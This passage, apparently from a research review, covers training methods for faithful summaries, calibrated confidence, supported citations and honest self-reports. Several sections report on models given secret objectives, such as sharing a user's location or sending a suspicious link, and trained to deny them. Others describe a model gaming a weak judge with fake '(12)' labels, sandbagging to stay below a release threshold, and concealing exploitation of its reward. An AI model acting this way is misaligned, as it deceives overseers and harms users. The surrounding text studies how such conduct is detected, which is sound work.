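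Penalising a wrong word shifts probability from it to the other tokens, in proportion to how likely they already were. If training penalises an invented "1932", "1931" may gain as much as a wording that leaves the date out, so the faithful examples have to show the model what to write instead.

### Labelling each token as faithful or corrupted

Token-Level Off-Policy Labeling (TOPL) trains a model to classify tokens rather than to write text. In *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) start with summaries that another model has inserted errors into. They attach a small classifier to a middle or late layer of the network and train it to predict whether each token is faithful or corrupted, while also adjusting the layers below through small add-on matrices. They then discard the classifier, keep the changes to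 the network and let the model write summaries as usual.

They tested the models on 11 summarisation datasets that were not used in training. An automatic checker scored each sentence from 0 to 1 for consistency with the source:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.822 |
| Unlikelihood on corrupted tokens | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| Classifier, one label per summary | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
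| Classifier, one label per token, all layers | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.833 |
| TOPL | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.840 |

The fairest comparison with summary-level labels is on Llama, where both classifiers changed the same layers and TOPL led by 4.8 points. On Qwen and Gemma, the summary-level classifier changed all layers and TOPL did not. When the token-level classifier also changed all layers, it led by only 1.0 point on Qwen and 1.7 on Gemma. Knowing where the error is and leaving the last layers unchanged both seem to help.

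TOPL did much worse when trained only on faithful tokens than when trained on a similar number of tokens with both labels. This is unsurprising, because a classifier trained without corrupted tokens can minimise its loss by labelling every token "faithful". The comparison with SFT is more informative about the value of corrupted tokens, and TOPL's lead over SFT ranged from 0.6 points on Llama to 2.2 on Qwen. Changing the share of corrupted tokens from a third to two thirds made little difference, so including both kinds mattered more than their ratio.

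Training with random labels provides a check on these gains. Llama and Gemma performed substantially worse with random labels than with correct ones, but Qwen still improved over its untrained version, so part of its gain does not come from learning which tokens are faithful.

Some evidence suggests that training changes more than the model's wording. The add-on matrices respond to certain directions in the model's internal state, and Huang, Carvalho and colleagues measured how well those directions separated faithful tokens from corrupted ones. The average AUROC was 0.75 after TOPL and 0.63 after SFT. When they pushed the internal state towards the "faithful" side, the model's summaries became more accurate up to a point, but pushing further made them less accurate. The model seems to use the distinction when it writes, although it generated no text during training.

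### How much credit correct facts should get

BALTO uses reinforcement learning rather than supervised fine-tuning, so it is only related evidence, but it directly varies the credit for correct details. The model writes an answer, and a second model marks which tokens in its factual claims are faithful and which are wrong. Each wrong token gets a credit of −1. If an answer has 8 wrong tokens and 80 faithful ones, each faithful token gets 0.1, so the credits sum to zero.

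Li and colleagues compared this balance with other levels of credit on the financial questions. Informativeness is measured against the untrained model's answers:

| Credit for each faithful token | Answers with no unsupported claim | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.6% | reference |
| None | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 40.6% | 62.4% |
| Fixed at 1 | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| Balanced | 92.5% | 57.9% |

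With a fixed credit of 1, the 80 faithful tokens in the example would outweigh the 8 wrong ones ten to one. Trained this way, the model kept more information but also many more errors. A large weight on correct facts in SFT might have a similar effect, though SFT trains on example answers rather than the model's own. Even balanced credit made the answers considerably less informative, so a developer should measure informativeness alongside faithfulness.

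Labelling faithful tokens as wrong did more harm than missing wrong ones. Mislabelling 20% of the faithful tokens reduced the share of answers with no unsupported claim to 76.5%, while missing 20% of the wrong tokens reduced it only to 87.5%.

### One citation, token by token

Suppose a model has five numbered passages to work from, and an example answer contains "The bridge carries 40,000 vehicles a day [3]." The citation has three tokens, and they do different jobs:

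| Token | What the model chooses there | Likely effect of extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | Whether to cite | More citations |
| Number | Which passage to name | Faster learning of the examples' choices |
| Closing bracket | Nothing | Almost none |

Suppose passages support 40 of 100 such sentences and the training examples cite exactly those 40, but the model can't distinguish them from the other 60. After ordinary SFT, it cites 40 sentences at random, of which 16 have support. A weight of 5 on the opening bracket raises the total to 77, of which 31 have support. In both cases, 60% of the citations are unsupported.

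Extra weight on the citation number, like extra weight on a confidence figure, mostly makes the model learn whatever the examples contain faster, including wrong citations. If the search system lists the best passage first, "1" will often be correct, and the extra weight may also make the model learn faster to write "1" without comparing the passages. The loss only measures how well the model predicts the number in the example, not whether that passage supports the sentence.

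*ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) appears to be a rare published case of giving citation tokens extra weight in SFT. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to restore missing citation markers in about 28,000 paragraphs from computer science papers. Markers are so rare that they tended to have little effect in ordinary training, so the researchers weighted them more heavily. On new paragraphs, 74% of the markers the model added were in the right place, and it found 60% of the places that needed one. The extra weight doesn't seem to have caused excessive citing, but the published comparisons are with models that weren't fine-tuned on this task, so they can't separate the effect of the weight from that of SFT.

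The marker contains no source number. Other parts of the system search for papers and choose among them. In a test of the whole system, the score for placing citations (F1, which combines precision and recall) was 90%, but the score for also naming the right paper was 39%, or 55% under a more lenient standard. A model can therefore place citations well while the system often names the wrong source.

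*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses one loss term to train the model to predict whether the next token is a citation and another to train it to pick the source, each with its own coefficient. Raising the first coefficient gives "cite" and "don't cite" the same extra weight, so in theory it speeds up learning without making citations more frequent. The full system improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% over the best earlier method, but it also changed how the model represents each source, so the coefficients may have contributed little.

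### Rewards for supported citations

A reward can check whether a cited passage supports a sentence, which a token weight can't. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a separate model to reward sentences that their cited passages supported and citations that were needed. A third reward covered the correctness of the answer. The team first trained Llama-2-7B with ordinary SFT on ChatGPT's cited answers, then on its own highest-scoring answers, and finally with reinforcement learning.

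In the table, the first figure is the share of sentences that their citations support, and the second is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 asks for longer explanations:

| Model | ASQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, two examples in the prompt | 14% / 15% | 14% / 9% |
| After SFT on ChatGPT's answers | 75% / 68% | 50% / 46% |
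| After SFT and rewards | 78% / 76% | 61% / 60% |
| ChatGPT | 75% / 71% | 51% / 48% |

SFT without extra weights taught the model to cite about as well as ChatGPT, whose answers it was imitating. Training with the rewards made it cite better than ChatGPT, although the same checker produced both the rewards and the scores. On expert questions outside the training data, the share of supported sentences rose from 51% to 66%, but the share of accurate claims stayed at about 84%.

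In a version trained on ASQA alone, removing the citation rewards and rewarding only correctness cut the share of supported sentences from 78% to 50%. The answers also became longer and captured slightly more of the correct information.

Upweighting the passage number could probably prevent few of the remaining errors. Huang, Hu and colleagues inspected 30 answers, and their percentages correspond to 19 citation errors. Only one was a mixed-up passage number. In 12, the model had misread or wrongly combined the passages. The other six were unnecessary citations, some of which the model had attached to an answer from its own memory. Citing a passage for an answer from memory is a failure of honesty as well as accuracy, because it misstates where the answer came from.

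### How much text a citation covers

Whether "[3]" supports a sentence also depends on how much text passage 3 contains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested this without training. They gave four models the same documents divided into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences, and compared citations that covered similar amounts of text. Citation quality was usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences. The best chunk size improved citation F1 by 2% to 97% (median 40%) over the finest division available, while overall answer correctness hardly changed.

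Part of that gain may come from the scoring, which counts a chunk as relevant if any of it is relevant, so larger chunks pass more easily. Wang and colleagues reply that their measure of whether the cited text fully supports a claim doesn't have this bias, and that it usually fell when chunks became very large. This is good evidence against very large chunks, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from one-sentence chunks to chunks of several sentences is real.

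For claims with 8 to 15 cited sentences, the models cited about nine separate sentences each time, and only 30% to 39% of them were relevant, so single-sentence citations may not be as easy for people to check as intended. A developer who plans to upweight source numbers should therefore settle the chunk size first. Otherwise, the weight would push the model to choose between sentences that don't support the claim on their own.

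## Training a model to report on its own earlier answer

A confidence statement or a citation is part of the answer it refers to, but an admission of error usually comes later, when someone asks about an answer the model has already given. The developer then has to choose weights for both the earlier answer and the report on it. If the training examples include wrong answers so that the model can admit to them, training on the whole conversation also teaches it those wrong answers.

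### Self-report fine-tuning

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) introduced self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*. They had GPT-4.1 write 385 school-level factual questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one, and put every question into two short conversations. In one, the assistant answers correctly, the user asks whether that was true, and the assistant confirms it. In the other, the assistant answers wrongly and then admits it. For example, when asked for the term for cell death caused by injury or disease, the assistant says "apoptosis" instead of "necrosis", and then says it was not telling the truth.

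They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations for three passes. Both assistant messages had a weight of 1, so the loss included the wrong first answers. They chose this because they wanted the model to make its own mistakes and then admit them. On 400 new questions, the trained model answered falsely 39% of the time. It judged the right and wrong answers it was given with 96% accuracy. Each training question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, so the best-fitting probability of a wrong answer under SFT is 50%, not far from the observed 39%.

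### From factual errors to hidden objectives

The surprising result came from tasks unlike a school quiz. GPT-4.1 acted as an assistant or a tutor over 20 to 150 turns. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, gave it an objective and told it to keep this confidential. The objectives were to book only American Airlines flights, share a user's location, obtain a user's email address and send a suspicious link. Li and colleagues then questioned the model.

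The untrained model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and claimed a secret objective at most 1% of the time when it had none. Its F1 score was 0.98, up from 0 before training. When asked further questions, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the untrained model revealed none. When the prompt supplied an innocent cover story, the share of true details stayed about as high on three of the four tasks. The trained model still pursued its secret objectives about as often as before training.

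The transfer from trivia to secret objectives is hard to explain as learned wording, but reduced obedience to system prompts might explain it. The system prompt had told the model to conceal its objective, and the trained model had become less obedient to system prompts in general. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request on unrelated matters, the model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues doubt that this drop accounts for most of the transfer, and 11 points does look too small to turn constant denial into near-constant admission.

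The evidence is much weaker for objectives that training has built into a model. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained Llama-3.3-70B to obey coded instructions hidden in the user's message and to deny doing so. Self-report fine-tuning then raised its confession rate from 0.6% to 58.5%. But the rate at which it obeyed the hidden instructions fell from 81% to 8%, so most of the confessions were false. The model also confessed on 28% of the prompts with no hidden instruction, and some confessions were stock phrases from training, such as "Yes, my last answer was not the truth."

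Training on ordinary instruction data removed the hidden behaviour just as thoroughly, so the experiment can't show whether self-report fine-tuning would reveal a more robust trained-in objective. It does show that a model can produce the learned admission when it has nothing to admit.

### Supplied errors and the model's own errors

A model that gets two in five easy questions wrong is unusable as a product. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to prevent these mistakes by changing where the wrong answers in the training data came from. They took questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in four to eight of ten attempts. In one version of the training data, the wrong first answer was an option the model had never chosen (a supplied error). In the other, it was a wrong answer the model had given. Both versions used the same questions, format and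 reports.

The model trained on supplied errors gave wrong answers to 48% of the factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before training. The figure was 43% for a model trained with the original 2025 recipe and 11% for the model trained on its own errors.

The post gives two baselines for the 11% error rate. The untrained model's error rate is essentially 0% in the introduction but 9% in the results. The first figure probably just follows from how the test questions were selected, since the model had got all of them right. The second looks like a fresh measurement, in which a model that samples its answers would miss a few questions it had answered correctly before. The 9% baseline is the fairer comparison. Measured against it, training on the model's own errors raised the error rate by about 2 points, and training on supplied errors raised it by 39.

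Most of the transfer disappeared as well. In one test, Chaurasia and colleagues attributed a right or wrong answer to the model, told it to argue for that answer and conceal any mistake, and then asked whether it had been truthful. They measured discrimination, the confession rate after wrong answers minus the rate after right ones. It was 48 points for the model trained on supplied errors and 5 for the model trained on its own errors, which was no better than without training. The test used only 100 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. On the tutoring tasks with secret objectives, the model trained on supplied errors again did far better, especially when the questions were open-ended.

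### Two explanations that failed

If the model believes its wrong answer, an example that makes it disown that answer would teach it to contradict its beliefs instead of reporting them honestly. Li and colleagues found something similar using very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training on reports that matched the facts produced almost no transfer, while training on reports that matched the model's belief restored much of it.

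Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether belief was the obstacle by building two more training sets from the model's own errors, matched for difficulty. On average, the model had given the wrong answer in 13% of its attempts in the first set and 65% in the second. If belief were the obstacle, training on the first set should have transferred better. Models trained on the two sets detected secret objectives about equally well, but far less well than a model trained on supplied errors.

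The model trained on its own errors did not simply learn to reject its own answers, since both models rejected 89% of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would never give. On wrong answers that GPT-4.1 would give, the model trained on its own errors rejected 47% and the other model 27%. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is nearly always asking about an answer the model would give, so training on the model's own errors may be the better method for that purpose, even though it transfers less to secret objectives.

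These results come only from GPT-4.1 and mostly from a single random seed, so the size of the gap could change in a repeat. The belief test was small and used one evaluation. Because GPT-4.1 is a closed model, nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanations against its internal states. The model also always gives almost no credence to a supplied error, so the source of an error can't be fully separated from how strongly the model believes it.

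### Masking the first answer

The obvious remedy for the factual errors is to mask the first answer in the training loss. This should prevent most of the false answers while still training the model to report on them. Masking did prevent most of the decline in how well the model followed system prompts, which Li and colleagues traced to training on false first answers.

Masking the first answer, or giving it any other weight, can't prevent effects that come from training on the report, whose wording can turn up in first answers. One of Basani and colleagues' trained models replied "That was a lie" when asked to expand on the sentence "It changed my life."

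Li and colleagues tried the mask, and the method lost most of its usefulness. Detection of secret objectives fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model revealed no details on any of the four.

Their results suggest this happened because the model had little left to learn except phrasing. Before any training, GPT-4.1 already reported accurately on about 99% of such answers, and even a large weight adds little training signal from tokens that the model already predicts this well. When Li and colleagues trained only on the first answers, report accuracy dropped to 72%. Training on false answers evidently makes the model less honest about them, which gives training on the reports something to correct. Consistent with this, they recovered part of the transfer by keeping the mask and adding a system prompt that ordered the model to answer falsely.

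The same explanation fits the comparison between supplied errors and the model's own, because a supplied error trains the model to state something it would otherwise reject, whereas its own errors add no new falsehoods. If this is right, masking the first answer should close most of the gap between the two versions, which could be tested on Chaurasia and colleagues' data. The loss of accuracy and the transfer would also have a common cause in this recipe, so no token weight would fully separate them.

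Intermediate weights might offer a compromise, but Li and colleagues compared only weights of 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.2 on wrong first answers and 1 on right ones, the tilt formula gives an error rate of 17% instead of 50%, but it is unknown how much transfer would remain.

Giving the report extra weight looks less promising. When Li and colleagues mixed an equal number of tokens of ordinary instruction data into their training data, the transfer did not weaken, and the model revealed more details. Changing 10% of the reports to the wrong verdict did weaken the transfer. As with confidence labels, the accuracy of the reports seems to matter more than their share of the loss.

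Developers can obtain dishonest answers for a model to correct without training it to give them. Anthropic trained models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, this raised the average honesty rate across 32 deliberately dishonest models from 27% to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Developers can also leave the deployed model unchanged and train a separate copy to answer questions about the deployed model's transcripts. Li and colleagues' copy still detected secret objectives with an F1 score of 0.90, although cover stories now misled it more.

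### Confessions and separate rewards

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for the same purpose. The model first answers the user. A system message then asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubtful judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

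In simplified form, each update makes the text that the model wrote more likely, in proportion to its reward:

$$R_{\text{answer}}\,\nabla\log p(\text{answer}) + R_{\text{report}}\,\nabla\log p(\text{report}\mid\text{answer})$$

If the answer and the report were both trained on the sum of their rewards, training would favour answers that are easy to report on, and a penalty for admitted violations would favour reports that leave them out. Training each on its own reward removes both incentives.

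Reward separation in confession training determines which reward applies to each part of the model's own text. A token weight in SFT only sets how strongly the model imitates a token in an example, whether or not it is honest. Reward separation also differs from masking, because the main answer is still trained on its own reward. SFT doesn't need this separation because the first answer in an example is fixed, and the loss on the report neither reinforces nor penalizes it. With either method, training on the report can still change the model's main answers because both use the same parameters.

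OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations that went unreported depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behaviour in the main answer but do not prevent it. In one experiment, a weak judge scored both the answers and the confessions on a task that required sentences of exact lengths. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. Its true accuracy fell, while its confessions improved until it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI also trained a control model without confessions, but its article gives no figures comparing the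 two models' main answers.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the result by the relative difficulty of answering and confessing. A model may solve a hard problem 10% of the time but fool the judge 50% of the time, so training favours fooling the judge. Admitting the trick is easy, and the evidence for it is easy to check. An honest confession therefore gets more reward on average, as long as the judge accepts true confessions more often than false ones. This explanation is plausible for deliberate tricks but less so for honest mistakes, and most of the failures to confess did come from confusion.

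Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often listed the behaviour as a failed objective, while the untrained model was more often unsure whether it had happened. This could equally reflect more careful checking or greater willingness to admit fault, and the tests were not designed to distinguish the two. Results seemed to get worse on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The model admitted giving wrong answers but often omitted its reason, which was to stay below a score that would have blocked its release.

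### When reports share the task's reward

How often a model honestly admits failure can drift if training doesn't reward it separately. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to admit failure on an arithmetic puzzle, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only solving the puzzle. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the final share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations could move the admission rate from one end of this range to near the other.

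One suspected cause is that when an attempt fails, the reward penalizes every token in it, including an honest admission at the end. Feng and colleagues shielded the report from this penalty, which is the closest equivalent in reinforcement learning to masking a span. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, admissions rose by 19 points on average. Follow-ups with up to 20 pairs did not show that shielding made the runs more consistent.

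A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts did help, cutting the spread between runs by about half. Applying it only to the 16 tokens around the report had no detectable effect, while applying it to the failed reasoning before the report worked about as well as applying it to everything. The short span may have received too little total penalty. Still, the result suggests that adjusting the weights on an admission's own tokens may not be enough to protect it.

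Asking for the report explicitly may be a simpler safeguard. Feng and colleagues trained models to open with "Thanks for the question." When the prompt didn't indicate whether to use the phrase, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt called for it, the models used it perfectly in 19 of 20 runs. Models trained with self-report fine-tuning or confessions also report on request, so they should be less likely to drift in this way than a model that volunteers its failures.

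### Keeping the report's training out of the answer

A stricter way to separate the report from the answer is to train separate parameters for the report. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that is off while the model answers and is turned on only to review the answer. Training the add-on therefore cannot change the answer, which no token weight or reward can guarantee.

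The researchers tested the add-on with a version of Llama-3.3-70B that another group had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward and to deny doing so. Without the add-on, the model never admitted this when questioned. With it, reviews were 96.0% accurate on an even mix of exploiting and clean answers, compared with 72.2% for an ordinary Llama model reading the same text.

The result was 96.0% whether the training answers came from the exploiting model or the ordinary one. The comparison isn't clean, because Dietz and colleagues left the four most relevant topics out of the exploiting model's set and trained each version only once. But this is the result we would expect from the account above, since the add-on never learns to produce the first answers, and the misbehaviour in the examples came from prompts designed to elicit it.

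*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) shares parameters between the assistant and a separate "observer" role, which reports on the assistant in the third person. Between training steps, the method pulls the assistant back towards its original outputs. On five kinds of misbehaviour that training did not cover, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907. The average was 0.877 for the same training in the assistant's own role, 0.864 for a version of Anthropic's honesty training, and 0.776 for asking the untrained assistant.

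Two larger models trained on the same reports scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which is good evidence that the observer draws on information inside the model it describes. General abilities held steady, but every other monitoring method worked better on average on the trained assistant than on the original, so training on the reports also changed the assistant, in this case helpfully.

Both designs still require the model to have registered the problem. Dietz and colleagues' add-on generalised well to most kinds of misbehaviour left out of its training, but did very badly on invented statistics. They suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false, in which case an honest report would not mention it.

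## Effects on the accuracy and content of the rest of the answer

An add-on that is off while the model answers cannot change the answer, but SFT usually trains the same parameters for everything the model writes. Extra weight on one span can then affect the rest of the answer in three ways:

- Shared parameters: an update that improves a confidence number also shifts the model's predictions at every other position.
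- Relative training: a heavier span takes up a larger share of each training step, so the rest of the answer gets a smaller share.
- Generation order: a model writes from left to right, so whatever it writes first becomes context for what follows.

Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" and one training answer in two orders:

| Order | Training answer |
|---|---|
| Confidence last | 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408. Confidence: 90% |
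| Confidence first | Confidence: 90%. 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so the answer is 408. |

Extra weight on the confidence statement can affect the solution through shared parameters or by changing how much the model is trained on the solution relative to the statement. These are the only routes when the statement comes last, because the model has already written the solution. If the statement comes first, the stated confidence can also influence the solution.

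Suppose half the training examples state 90% confidence and have correct solutions 90% of the time, while the other half state 30% and have correct solutions 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart, it learns to be right 60% of the time. By the tilt formula, giving "30%" a weight of 3 makes the model state it in three quarters of cases. If the confidence statement comes before the solution, accuracy falls to 45%, because the model has learned that wrong solutions often follow "30%". If the statement comes after the solution, the same weight would leave accuracy at 60%, apart from any effect of the other two routes.

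A model that really works out the multiplication should depend much less on the number it started with. But order matters for refusals, since Kim and Kim reduced over-refusal just by moving the stock statement to the end.

Asking a model to state its confidence can affect its solution even when the statement comes last, because the request comes before the solution. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 49.0% on five mathematics benchmarks when they read its confidence from token probabilities, and 46.4% when they had it state a number. Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, measured a difference in the other direction for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, with 61% accuracy when the prompt asked for confidence and 51% when it did not. A fair test of confidence training should therefore use the same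 prompt before and after training.

### Training on confidence alone

The clearest evidence for the shared-parameter route comes from *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, which trained reasoning models on a confidence label and masked everything else. The researchers cut off the models' reasoning at intermediate points and had them give their current answer. They used the geometric mean of that answer's token probabilities as the label, so they needed no answer key. In ordinary use, the trained models did not write confidence statements, so generation order cannot have caused any change.

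The models nevertheless reasoned more briefly. These are averages over five benchmarks of mathematics, science and coding:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | −11.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | −10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4% | 69.5% | −19.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4% | 70.8% | −11.1% |

A control with shuffled labels supports this interpretation. When the researchers assigned the same percentages to points in the reasoning at random, Gemma's output length did not change and Nemotron's grew by 4%. With the correct labels, both models shortened their reasoning by about 10% on the same test. The models must have learned something about their own progress that also affected how long they reasoned.

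*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) also applied the loss only to a confidence score, not to the reasoning, and reports that models began to check their own answers.

Because the parameters are shared, training on confidence can also reduce accuracy. Qwen3-8B lost about 15 points of accuracy when Wang and colleagues trained it on confidence alone. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* used only 600 problems and generated new reasoning from the current model in each round, which may have kept the model closer to its starting point.

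### Accuracy against calibration in reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together creates a conflict. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, let φ be the confidence attached to the response, and let ℓ be the calibration loss at average confidence c. They show that the two training directions have the inner product

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{accuracy}}, \nabla J_{\text{calibration}}\rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$$

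For an overconfident model, raising c increases the loss, so the derivative is positive. The covariance is positive if correct responses tend to have higher confidence. The inner product is then negative, so a step that improves calibration also partly moves the model in a direction that lowers accuracy.

Suppose a model gives two responses to a question equally often, a right one with 90% confidence and a wrong one with 70%. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 50%. It could reduce its average confidence by stating lower numbers or by giving the wrong response more often. If the wrong response rises to 60% of cases, average confidence falls to 78%.

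The derivation treats accuracy as a fixed target while confidence changes, but in this example accuracy also falls, to 40%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 30 points to 38. If the derivation accounted for this fall, calibration training would favour the right response here. The proof therefore shows how interference can arise when training uses a fixed accuracy estimate, but not that the two goals inherently conflict.

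Their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), separates the tokens. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a special marker, then its confidence. The reward for a correct answer applies only to tokens before the marker. The reward for confidence applies only to tokens after it, and penalises the distance between the stated number and a target that blends the success rate on the question with the outcome of this response. The averages over five mathematics benchmarks were:

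| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate token groups | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Separating the tokens raised accuracy by 3.5 points and halved expected calibration error (ECE). On three coding benchmarks, DCPO and training on correct answers alone both averaged about 51% accuracy, but DCPO had a lower average ECE (0.175 vs. 0.287).

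Combined rewards don't always reduce accuracy, however. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and tested it on eight mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 64.2% with the answer reward alone, 64.7% with DCPO and 65.3% with RLCR, which uses one reward for the whole response.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* found no loss of accuracy either. After the model had finished reasoning and stated a confidence p, it received a reward of 2p − p² if it was right and −p² if it was wrong, which is algebraically the same as RLCR's reward. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

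The form of this reward preserves the model's incentive to answer correctly. The reward is never negative for a right answer or positive for a wrong one. If the model has a chance η of being right and states exactly that, its expected reward is η², which increases with accuracy. If the reward contained only the squared error, the model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

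Training changed the model's probabilities most per token at the confidence digit, but most of the total change was in the reasoning, which has far more tokens. The reward covered the whole response, so the change in the reasoning doesn't come from shared parameters alone.

### What carries over to SFT

The conflict that Ma and colleagues describe depends on the model choosing among its own responses. Like the separate rewards for confessions, SFT avoids this conflict, because each training example fixes the solution. Interference through shared parameters is still possible.

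The accuracy gains don't carry over. Reinforcement learning can make right answers more common while it trains confidence, whereas SFT imitates whatever solutions the examples contain. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compared the two, along with temperature scaling, which adjusts the confidence figures afterwards without retraining the model. The averages over five sets of factual questions were:

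| Method | Exactly correct answers | ECE | Wrong answers with confidence above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.5% | 0.357 | 88.5% |
| Temperature scaling, one setting | 24.5% | 0.185 | 69.4% |
| Temperature scaling, adjusted per question | 24.5% | 0.166 | 53.4% |
| SFT on a continuous confidence target | 21.1% | 0.226 | 7.3% |
| SFT on four confidence levels | 22.4% | 0.204 | 8.6% |
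| Reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 0.036 | 3.2% |

Both SFT methods lost accuracy and had a higher ECE than temperature scaling. They were much better at avoiding confident errors, though a model can do this partly by stating low confidence in general. The comparison can't show how the SFT methods lost accuracy, but it makes temperature scaling a baseline that weighted SFT should beat.

### Wrong answers in the training data

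Teaching a model to express low confidence requires examples, and the obvious source is its own wrong answers. If 398 is wrong, an ordinary SFT loss on "The answer is 398. Very low confidence" also trains the model to answer 398, the same problem that occurs in self-report training.

Hager and colleagues tested how many such examples to include. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how often each group appeared. They then converted these frequencies into estimated chances of being right, using questions with known answers. Each training example joined an answer to one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". The results for two small models, as accuracy and AUROC, were:

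| Wrong answers allowed per question | Instruct-T5 | FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.9% / 0.723 | 60.9% / 0.868 |
| 1 | 48.6% / 0.737 | 62.0% / 0.876 |
| 2 | 44.9% / 0.751 | 61.4% / 0.873 |
| 3 | 44.7% / 0.757 | 61.1% / 0.883 |

Instruct-T5's AUROC improved modestly, but its accuracy fell by 8 points. FLAN-T5's accuracy barely changed. Hager and colleagues suggest that FLAN-T5 was more resistant to change because it had already been trained on these questions.

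Even when trained without wrong answers, Instruct-T5 had an AUROC of 0.723. Right answers that the model seldom produces also get low confidence labels, so training on them can teach it to express low confidence without teaching it errors.

The main experiments allowed at most one wrong answer per question. Compared with prompting the untrained model for its confidence, training raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.24 in all four tests, but it lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points in three of them and by 8 points for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. Hager and colleagues describe the accuracy losses as small, which is fair for most of these tests but not for the 8-point loss.

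### Deleting or flagging doubtful claims

A long answer may include claims both inside and outside the model's knowledge. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to prepare such answers for SFT. Its method, UNIT, splits each training answer into separate claims and scores a claim as more uncertain when the model puts more probability on wordings that would contradict it. One version, UNITcut, deletes the most uncertain quarter of claims. The other, UNITref, keeps the answer intact and lists the uncertain claims in a closing reflection.

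Neither version changes token weights, so this is related evidence about adding and removing spans. The next table covers biographies written after training on LFRQA, a set of detailed answers to questions in seven fields. A judge model scored informativeness against a fixed baseline and ignored accuracy, and the scores for UNITref leave out the reflection:

| Model | Training answers | True claims | Informativeness |
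|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 50.2% | 15.6% |
| | Uncertain claims deleted | 70.5% | 10.0% |
| | Uncertain claims flagged | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 49.6% | 47.5% |
| | Uncertain claims deleted | 54.4% | 39.7% |
| | Uncertain claims flagged | 44.9% | 36.0% |

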